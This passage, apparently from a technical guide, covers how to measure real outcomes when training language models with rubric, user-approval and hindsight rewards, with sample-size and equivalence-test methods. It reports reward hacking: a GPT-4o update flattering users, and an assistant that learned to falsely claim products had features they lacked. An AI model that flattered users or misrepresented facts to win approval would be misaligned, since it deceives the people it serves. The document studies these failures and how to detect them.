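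Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge in some runs and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in others. To find judging errors, they had three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) assess the same responses against the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the training judge newly counted as met and calculated the share that all three stronger models rejected.

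With the weak judge, this share grew from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the better judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. A common error was to give credit for only one part of a two-part criterion. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many.

A better judge didn't solve the second problem. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three stronger models to compare the policy trained on medical questions with the better judge to the original model from before training. With the rubrics, they favored the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, they favored the original model on 78.4%. The same models judged both comparisons, so the rubrics caused the reversal.

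| Quality rated without the rubric, on a seven-point scale | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The likely reason is that rubrics mostly reward responses for including particular content. In a sample of 500 prompts, criteria that did this carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that required a check for errors or the absence of something carried 8.6%. Rubric writers can easily list facts that an answer should mention, but not every false or irrelevant statement it might make. During training, the share of criteria of the first kind that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses became longer and made more claims, including more incorrect ones.

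The ratings without rubrics also come from AI judges, which clearly penalized the extra length, so the trained policy's low ratings may partly reflect a preference for shorter answers. The rise in incorrect claims is better evidence, but an answer with twice as many claims will contain twice as many errors even if the error rate stays the same. The share of claims that are wrong would be a fairer measure of accuracy, though the number of false claims may matter more to a patient who believes all of them. Mahmoud and colleagues also note that their analysis of the rubrics is correlational.

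An outside benchmark, HealthBench, would have revealed only part of the problem. It is a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and it had no role in the training. It detected the damage from judging errors, since the policy trained with the weak judge peaked on it at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain. But the policy trained with the better judge kept improving on HealthBench to the end, although judges without rubrics rated it worse than the original model. HealthBench also gives 76.1% of its weight to things a response should contain, so it shares the training rubrics' main weakness.

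### User approval

Chatbot users know what they wanted, but they may not notice when the chatbot misleads or flatters them. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

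The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI, as quoted in Willison (2025), says that this change and several others had each looked beneficial but may together have made the model sycophantic. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's view that the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Since OpenAI changed several things at once, the episode doesn't show how much harm the ratings-based reward did by itself.

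OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news article from DeepLearning.AI, the model seemed slightly "off" to some expert testers, but users responded well to it in A/B tests, which compare two versions on live traffic. The company released the update based on those results.

The A/B tests used new conversations, so in one sense they were independent of the training data, but they measured the same kind of reaction that the thumbs-up reward had trained the model to produce. A user who enjoys hearing that a bad business plan is brilliant may press thumbs-up during training and also favor the new version in an A/B test. The testers' unease came from a different kind of evidence and turned out to be justified, but it was informal and hard to weigh against measured approval.

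In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on focusing too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A natural remedy is to ask users for feedback later, when they know how the advice turned out.

### Feedback after the consequences

Waiting for real consequences is slow, and letting people act on bad advice can be unethical. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore simulated the consequences in *RLHS*. They trained small Llama models as shopping assistants. Each simulated customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but could learn the features of three products only by asking the assistant. The customer then bought one product or none.

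In the ordinary version, the customer rated the assistant right away. In the other version, called hindsight simulation, the customer first learned whether the product met the requirement. A larger Llama model played the customer and simulated the outcome. Liang and colleagues also calculated how well each customer had really done:

- 0 for buying nothing
- −1 for buying a product that didn't meet the requirement
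- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid

With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the true result fell below zero. The assistant had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction and the true result both improved.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the trained assistants in ten shopping scenarios.

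| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True result (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants are equally good by the first measure, but the one trained on immediate ratings is much worse by the other three. In this case, the only problem with user approval was that it was measured too early.

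The method works because the simulation doesn't depend on what the assistant said. If the assistant falsely describes a television as 8K, the customer may expect 8K, but the simulated outcome still comes from the product's real features. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation is safe in this respect, since the assistant's claims about a product can't improve its simulated outcome. But the assistant can still benefit from the simulation's errors. If the simulation wrongly makes expensive televisions seem more reliable, the assistant can earn higher ratings by steering customers toward them.

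Hindsight can also be incomplete. In the human study, people who didn't buy anything got no new information before their second rating, so they would not have known if the assistant had talked them out of a suitable product. Shopping is also easy to simulate because a list of features determines whether a purchase was right. Simulating the consequences of changing careers or ending a relationship would require knowledge that nobody has.

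For such questions, researchers can follow up with real people. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial with 2,302 people in the United Kingdom. Most talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked with it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem reported following the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

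Acting on advice is useful only if the advice is good, so Luettgau and colleagues measured both whether participants followed GPT-4o's advice and how their well-being changed. GPT-4o would have done well on the first measure alone, since participants followed even high-stakes advice in more than 60% of cases. For the second, the researchers combined questionnaires into one well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower, relative to where they started, than a control group who had talked about hobbies. At the follow-up, the difference was −0.02 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.04), so there was no sign of a lasting benefit from discussing a problem instead of hobbies.

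People who followed the advice reported greater improvements in well-being than people who did not, but the same difference appeared among people who had talked about hobbies. The difference therefore does not show that the advice worked. People who are ready to make changes in their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better afterwards.

Giving GPT-4o personal information about participants raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Participants who got this personalized advice also had slightly higher well-being at follow-up (by 0.05) than those who got generic advice. Because participants were randomly assigned, this comparison is better evidence about a feature than a comparison of people who did and didn't follow the advice. Even the personalized advice did no better than a chat about hobbies.

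Well-being is closer to what people want from advice than approval is, but it is a blunt measure. Someone may get useful help with a job application without feeling happier three weeks later, and a single conversation is a small influence on a person's life. The control group also talked with GPT-4o, so the trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none. For career advice, researchers could also record whether people got the job they wanted. That would be more sensitive to good advice, but it would be weak evidence of whether the job suited them.

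### When the outcome becomes the reward

Using a good outcome measure as the reward can improve the policy, as rewards for correct answers often do. But the measure then stops being an independent check, because training reinforces whatever scores well, including behavior that scores well only through the measure's errors.

The Gaussian example with content and padding can show by how much. Let T be a response's real value and let the measure used as the reward be

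M = T + e

where e is its error. T has a variance of 1, e has a variance of 0.5, and the two are independent. With a KL penalty and β at 1, optimization raises the average of T by 1 and the average of e by 0.5. M therefore rises by 1.5, and a third of the apparent gain is error.

Now suppose the developer has a second measure, H = T + h, that played no part in training. Its average changes by

(variance of T + covariance of e and h) / β

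If the errors e and h are unrelated, H rises by 1, the real gain. Individual errors in H can be large, provided the developer measures enough responses to average them out. If h is the same as e, H rises by 1.5 and the developer learns nothing from it. The A/B tests of GPT-4o were closer to the second case, because their users were probably susceptible to the same flattery as the users who gave the thumbs-up ratings.

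An imperfect measure can still be informative if its errors differ from those of the reward. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used this idea to detect when training stops helping. They trained a Qwen model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored the model's answers on a difficult part of HealthBench. Both scores rose at first. Around step 240, the Sonnet score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the GPT-4o-mini score kept rising to 72%. On scientific questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak.

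Yang and colleagues point out that a fixed bias can't explain this pattern. A judge that scores every response five points too low will lower the whole curve but won't turn a rise into a fall. They also acknowledge that the stronger judge's errors could change as the policy changes. If answers get longer during training and the judge dislikes length, its score could fall even though the answers are no worse. But if the judge overrates long answers and its score still falls as they get longer, the real decline is probably larger than the measured one. Knowing the direction of a judge's bias is therefore useful even when its size is unknown.

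Both of their judges applied rubrics, so the comparison can detect judging errors but not important criteria that the rubrics omit. The "self-internalization gap", a warning sign proposed by Mahmoud and colleagues, has the same limit. It compares how likely a policy is to give certain responses with and without the rubric in its prompt, so it needs no outside judge. The gap correlated with the stronger models' scores during training at 0.91 to 0.97, but it measures how well the policy has absorbed the rubric and can't reveal that the rubric is incomplete.

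Developers can also vary the reward during training. Yang and colleagues left out a random 30 to 50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so that no single criterion always earned points. This raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 50.4% to as much as 57.4% on scientific questions, and by up to 2 points for the same model on medical questions. The policy still got worse after its peak in both cases, so this method reduces but doesn't remove the need for a held-out measure.

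A held-out measure loses some of its independence whenever a developer acts on it. Suppose a developer trains 20 equally good policies and keeps the one with the highest held-out score. If each score has a standard error of one point, the winner's score will be about 1.9 points too high on average, even though no policy was trained on that measure. Scoring the chosen policy on new questions after all the choices are made removes this error, but not errors in the measure itself, such as a judge's tendency to favor confident answers.

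To check whether a rise in measured accuracy is real, the developer needs a different kind of measure. On math problems, a rule-based checker rejects right answers in unusual notation, while an AI judge accepts some wrong answers that look plausible. A policy that only learns standard notation will improve mainly on the checker, and one that only learns to sound plausible will improve mainly on the judge. If both scores rise, a real improvement is more likely. The developer can then have an expert examine a few hundred accepted answers from each policy, original and optimized. If the share that are correct is clearly lower for the optimized policy, Prentice's condition fails and the rise in measured accuracy overstates the gain.

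## How much does an outcome measurement cost, and how large must it be?

An expert can check a few hundred answers in a few days. Finding out whether advice works once someone follows it can take months, and the result may still be too imprecise to answer the question.

### The price of carrying out research ideas

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) reports these costs in unusual detail. In an earlier study, experts who read only proposals had rated research ideas from a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) above ideas from human researchers. Si and colleagues therefore recruited 43 researchers to carry out one idea each, with 24 ideas from the model and 19 from people. Each researcher chose a topic and received a random idea within it, without knowing who had written it. Running the experiments and writing a short paper took each researcher an average of 103 hours.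 Another 58 experts then wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

The researchers earned $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, and the reviewers earned $50 per review. At these rates, labor cost about $120,000 in total, or nearly $2,900 per idea, before computing costs. Another 23 researchers joined the study but did not finish.

| Average rating (1 to 10) | AI ideas, proposal → project | Human ideas, proposal → project |
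|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 → 4.73 | 4.91 → 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 → 3.90 | 4.40 → 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 → 4.13 | 4.83 → 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 → 3.41 | 4.60 → 3.97 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four ratings. Experts who read only the proposals often assumed that the method would work, while those who reviewed the projects could see whether it did.

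The study shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, but not that they ended up worse. With each idea's scores averaged into one, none of the differences between the finished projects was statistically significant. The difference in how far the two groups' scores fell is larger because it adds the gap before the work to the gap after it. On the overall rating, the AI ideas led by 0.79 points before the work and trailed by 0.56 after it, so their score fell by 1.35 points more than that of the other ideas.

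The ratings of the proposals also predicted poorly which ideas would do well. The correlation between an idea's overall rating before and after was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones, though both figures are imprecise because there were so few ideas. Li and Chen (2026) report a similar problem in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*. In 10 of 26 pairs, a judge who saw only the text preferred an untested rewrite of an idea to the version its authors had carried out.

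After all this work, the final measure was still expert opinion. The reviewers saw experimental results, so their ratings had a better basis than before, but a well-written paper could still have impressed them more than its results justified. A more direct measure would be how much each method improved on existing ones in a standard test, or whether other researchers later used it.

### The number of answers

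Most outcome tests compare two success rates, such as the share of questions that readers answer correctly with each of two policies. If the true rates are p₁ and p₂, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent answers. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference where none exists to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting half the difference takes about four times as many answers.

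| True rates | Independent answers per group | People per group, with 20 answers each |
|---|---|---|
| 41% and 56% | 170 | 25 |
| 44.3% and 48.2% | 2,560 | 370 |
| 49% and 51% | 9,800 | 1,420 |

The rates in the first row are the TriviaQA accuracies with and without the strongest length penalty, and those in the second are the comprehension scores from the simplification study. The last column assumes that answers from the same person are somewhat alike, as explained below.

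Small tests can easily put policies in the wrong order. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book on reinforcement learning for language models, reports a ranking based on 36 samples that changed when the test grew to 500. With 36 answers per policy and success rates around 50%, a difference must exceed 30 percentage points to have an 80% chance of reaching statistical significance.

Testing several features takes even more answers if the researcher corrects for the added risk of false positives. A simple correction for five features lowers the allowed false-positive rate for each from 5% to 1%, which requires about 50% more answers. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, corrects for every comparison a researcher makes, including those that would otherwise go unreported.

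### Repeated answers and related questions

The formula counts independent answers, but a careful reader tends to do well on every question and a hurried one badly. If each person gives m answers, and any two answers from one person have a correlation of ρ, the required number of answers grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 answers per person and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. Detecting the difference between 44.3% and 48.2% then takes about 7,400 answers per group (370 people) instead of 2,560. Asking each person more questions reduces the number of people needed, but at this correlation the study would need at least 256 people per group even if each of them answered thousands of questions.

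In the simplification study, Guidroz and colleagues collected 49,582 answers, or about 8,260 per group if the six groups were equal in size. They correctly treated each person's share of right answers as a single observation. Their 95% interval for the gain is about as wide as 3,450 independent answers per group would have given, so they needed roughly 2.4 times as many answers as they would have if the answers had been independent. Part of this increase comes from differences in difficulty between the subject areas, because each person read texts from only one.

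The same issue explains why two analyses in the study of research ideas disagree. The human projects scored significantly higher overall when Si and colleagues counted all 181 reviews as independent, but the difference was no longer significant when they averaged the reviews of each project. The first analysis was also more lenient because it tested for a difference in only one direction, but its main weakness is that it treats four reviews of one project as evidence about four ideas.

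Questions can be related too. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors for Anthropic's models with and without accounting for this. On DROP, which has many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one, so a developer who ignored the grouping would overestimate the test's effective size by a factor of about nine. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, an exam with 12,032 questions. For four of the nine pairs of neighbors in the ranking, the exam had too few questions to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. Adjusting for questions from the same subject raised this to six pairs.

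If an AI judge measures the outcome, the result also depends on which judge the developer picked and how the instructions were worded, and adding more questions doesn't remove this noise. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines*, found that the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% too small in two applications because they left out this noise. On a safety benchmark, using three judges with three versions of the instructions cut the standard error by 49% compared with using one of each, at nine times the cost. If all the judges share a bias toward the feature under test, averaging their results doesn't remove it.

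### Training runs

Training a policy adds another source of random variation. The random seed, a number that initializes the random choices in training, affects the order of the data and often the sampled responses, so two runs that differ only in their seeds can produce noticeably different policies.

In the length-penalty experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, the four training runs with the strongest penalty differed so much from one another that another 10,000 questions would hardly have made the result more precise.

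How much scores vary between training runs depends on the method and the task. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), which has AI agents improve small language models, reports standard deviations over three seeds that are mostly between 1 and 3 points but reach 6.9 on programming. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) found a standard deviation of about 4.3 points on one language task. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between training runs was about twice the sampling error that researchers usually report.

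If runs have a standard deviation of s, and the test has enough questions to make other noise negligible, each policy needs about

2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · s² / (difference)²

training runs.

| True difference | Runs per policy if s is 2 points | Runs per policy if s is 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 3 | 16 |
| 3 points | 7 | 44 |
| 2 points | 16 | 99 |

The smallest numbers in the table are too optimistic, since three runs give only a rough estimate of the variation between runs. Averaging over several tests can reduce the variation between seeds. *SD-Search* (2026) trained two methods for answering questions with a search engine on five seeds each. Their average accuracies were 42.8% and 40.4%, each with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, so the 2.4-point difference is nearly five times its standard error. Results varied much more on individual tests, especially small ones.

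### What a test without a significant result means

Suppose a feature raises comprehension from 44.3% to 48.2%, and researchers test it with 170 independent answers per group. They would have only an 11% chance of finding a significant improvement. The other 89% of the time, they would report no significant effect, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the reward model is biased toward a useless feature. Kotawala makes the same point about leaderboards, where failing to detect a gap between two models doesn't mean they are equally good.

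Researchers can use an equivalence test to support the claim that a feature adds nothing useful. Before collecting data, they choose a margin, which is the largest effect they would consider unimportant. They then calculate a 90% interval for the effect and conclude that the policies are equivalent only if the whole interval lies within the margin in both directions. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate.

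Suppose a difference must be at least 3 points to matter, success rates are near 50%, and the measured improvement is half a point. With 5,000 independent answers per group, the 90% confidence interval runs from −1.1 to 2.1 points, so any effect is probably too small to matter. With 500 per group, it runs from −4.7 to 5.7 points, so the feature could be useful, harmful or neither. Both results would be reported as "no significant improvement".

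If the policies are equal, an equivalence test with this margin needs about 4,760 answers per group for 80% power. Researchers who only want to rule out a worthwhile benefit can ignore the lower limit and need about 3,400 per group. Either way, showing that a feature doesn't help takes thousands of answers, which may be one reason convincing evidence that a feature is useless is so rare.

The margin has to come from the decision at hand. If lists make an answer take 10% longer to read, the developer might set the margin at the gain in comprehension that would justify the extra time. The developer could also use the reward model's own weights. If the model rewards a list as much as a 4-point improvement in comprehension, a benefit clearly below 4 points is enough to show that it overrates lists. The margin has to be chosen before the study, because with a wide enough margin any weak study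 could be presented as proof of equivalence.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) builds on a method that fixes equivalence bounds in advance and also includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. There is no real difference between them, so a procedure that often finds one must be underestimating its noise. A developer could run the same check on two sets of responses from the reference policy before testing any feature.

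### Getting more from fewer measurements

The easiest way to reduce the number of answers needed is to give both policies the same prompts and compare them prompt by prompt, so that differences in difficulty cancel. If success on the same prompt has a correlation of 0.5 between the policies, the example with 2,560 answers per group needs only about 1,280. Across 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that pairing reduced the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15. Pairing helps only if the policies tend to succeed on the same prompts, which is likely when one was trained from the other. Pairing is harder with human readers because reading one version of a text affects how they read the other. Each reader can instead see some texts with lists and others without, provided that the lists in one text don't affect how they read the next.

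**Several answers per prompt.** A policy may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Miller's formula for paired tests separates this noise from real differences between questions:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / δ²

Here δ is the difference to detect, and ω² measures how much the gap between the policies' true success rates varies across questions. σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of repeated answers to one question, and K is the number of answers sampled from each policy. In Miller's example with 198 questions, raising K from 1 to 10 reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Further sampling yields smaller and smaller improvements because it does not reduce ω².

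Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, tested how much pairing and averaging help with real models. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, two typical models must differ by 11 points to reach significance without either method. With both, 2 to 4 points are enough. Wang found that noise from repeated answers is usually larger than noise from the choice of questions, so sampling more answers is often worthwhile. Averaging over answers assumes that the developer cares about average performance, although a user normally sees only one answer.

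Readers differ in skill, and covariate adjustment using a short reading test can remove some of the variance this adds to the outcome. If the test has a correlation of r with the outcome, adjusting for it reduces the variance by a fraction r², so a correlation of 0.6 reduces the number of participants needed by 36%. Readers must take the test before they see any responses, because adjusting for something the policy affects, such as reading time, could remove part of the benefit that the study is meant to measure.

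A covariate that doesn't predict the outcome doesn't reduce the sample size needed. For the research ideas, human ideas' overall ratings before and after had a correlation of only 0.16, so adjusting for the earlier rating would have reduced the variance by less than 3%. Si and colleagues instead subtracted the earlier rating to measure the fall, which makes a comparison more precise only when the correlation is above about 0.5. The subtraction therefore didn't remove noise, and their result was clear because the two gaps added up to a large difference.

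Using best-of-N before training avoids the cost of training runs and the variation between seeds, and one set of samples can serve for several values of N and several reward models. It is a good substitute for training only if stronger optimization would change the outcome in the same direction.

**Simulated users.** A language model can play thousands of patients or customers for the price of a few real ones, but the results may be far off, as they were for the simulated patients in the medical trial by Bean and colleagues. Researchers can correct for this by having real people try a random selection of the same cases:

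estimate = simulated average over all cases + average of (real − simulated) over the selected cases

Suppose simulated patients reach the right conclusion in 61% of cases with the reference policy and 66% with the new one. In the selected cases, real people score 26 points lower than simulated ones with the reference policy and 33 points lower with the new one. Subtracting these gaps gives corrected rates of 35% and 33%, so an apparent gain of 5 points becomes a loss of 2. Each policy needs its own correction, because a policy can learn to write in ways that suit simulated users better than real ones.

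This saves money only if simulated and real results rise and fall together from case to case. If the two have equal variance and a correlation of 0.8, the correction needs 60% fewer real people than a study without simulation. At a correlation of 0.5 or below, it saves nothing.

Some outcomes, such as whether career advice leads to a job, take months to appear. Susan Athey and colleagues proposed combining several early measures into a surrogate index that predicts the long-term outcome. Researchers fit a formula to older data that contain both the early measures and the eventual result. They then apply the formula to the early measures from the new experiment and compare the average predictions for the two policies.

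Suppose that, in the older data, people who sent an application within a week were 20 percentage points more likely to have a job after six months, and people who had a friend check their application were 15 points more likely. The new policy raises the share who apply quickly from 40% to 50% but lowers the share who ask a friend from 30% to 20%. The predicted effect is

0.20 × 10 − 0.15 × 10 = 0.5 percentage points

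A developer who had measured only quick applications would have expected a gain of 2 points.

The index is valid only if the policy affects the long-term outcome entirely through the early measures. This is Prentice's condition applied to the whole set of measures instead of one, which makes it easier to satisfy but just as hard to prove. If the new policy also makes the applications more generic, and nobody measured that, the prediction will be too high. The formula must also hold for the new users, which is doubtful if the older data come from people who never used a chatbot.

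### From cheap tests to expensive ones

Few developers can afford to run the full test on every feature that changes a score. It makes sense to start with tests that need only model calls, and to save training runs and long studies for features on which the earlier tests were inconclusive.

| Test | Main cost | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the feature in existing responses and score both versions | Model calls | The score doesn't change, so there is no reward to investigate |
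| Best-of-N on tasks that a program can check | Many sampled responses | The outcome clearly gets worse |
| Pilot study with a few dozen people | A few days | The full study would be too large to afford |
| Randomized study of edited responses | Hundreds of people | Any benefit is clearly smaller than the margin |
| Reinforcement learning with several seeds | Repeated training runs | The outcome clearly gets worse |
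| Study of people who use the trained policies | Hundreds of people, sometimes for months | |

The pilot is for estimating the quantities in the formulas, such as how strongly one person's answers correlate with each other and how closely simulated users match real ones. It is too small to show whether the feature works. Its estimates are rough, so it is safer to plan for somewhat more people than the formulas give.

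Studying edited responses before training makes sense because people's time is often cheaper than it seems. Comparing 44.3% with 48.2% takes about 740 people in total, at 20 answers each. If each half-hour session pays $6, the total is about $4,500, less than the cost of carrying out two research ideas. Tasks that require skill cost far more per answer. Wen and colleagues needed about 150 hours of human evaluation for their study of misleading answers.

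A small test can justify stopping only if it gives a clear result, such as a definite decline under best-of-N. Finding no significant change is not enough, because the developer may have used too few prompts or too small an N to detect one.

Developers who watch results come in may also be tempted to stop as soon as a difference becomes significant. If they check at five evenly spaced points and use the usual 5% threshold each time, they will find a difference in about 14% of studies where none exists. To avoid this, they can fix the number of answers in advance or use a sequential test, which remains valid however often they look. A sequential test requires stronger evidence. In Kotawala's analysis of MMLU-Pro, it roughly doubled the threshold for separating two models and left one more pair too close to separate.
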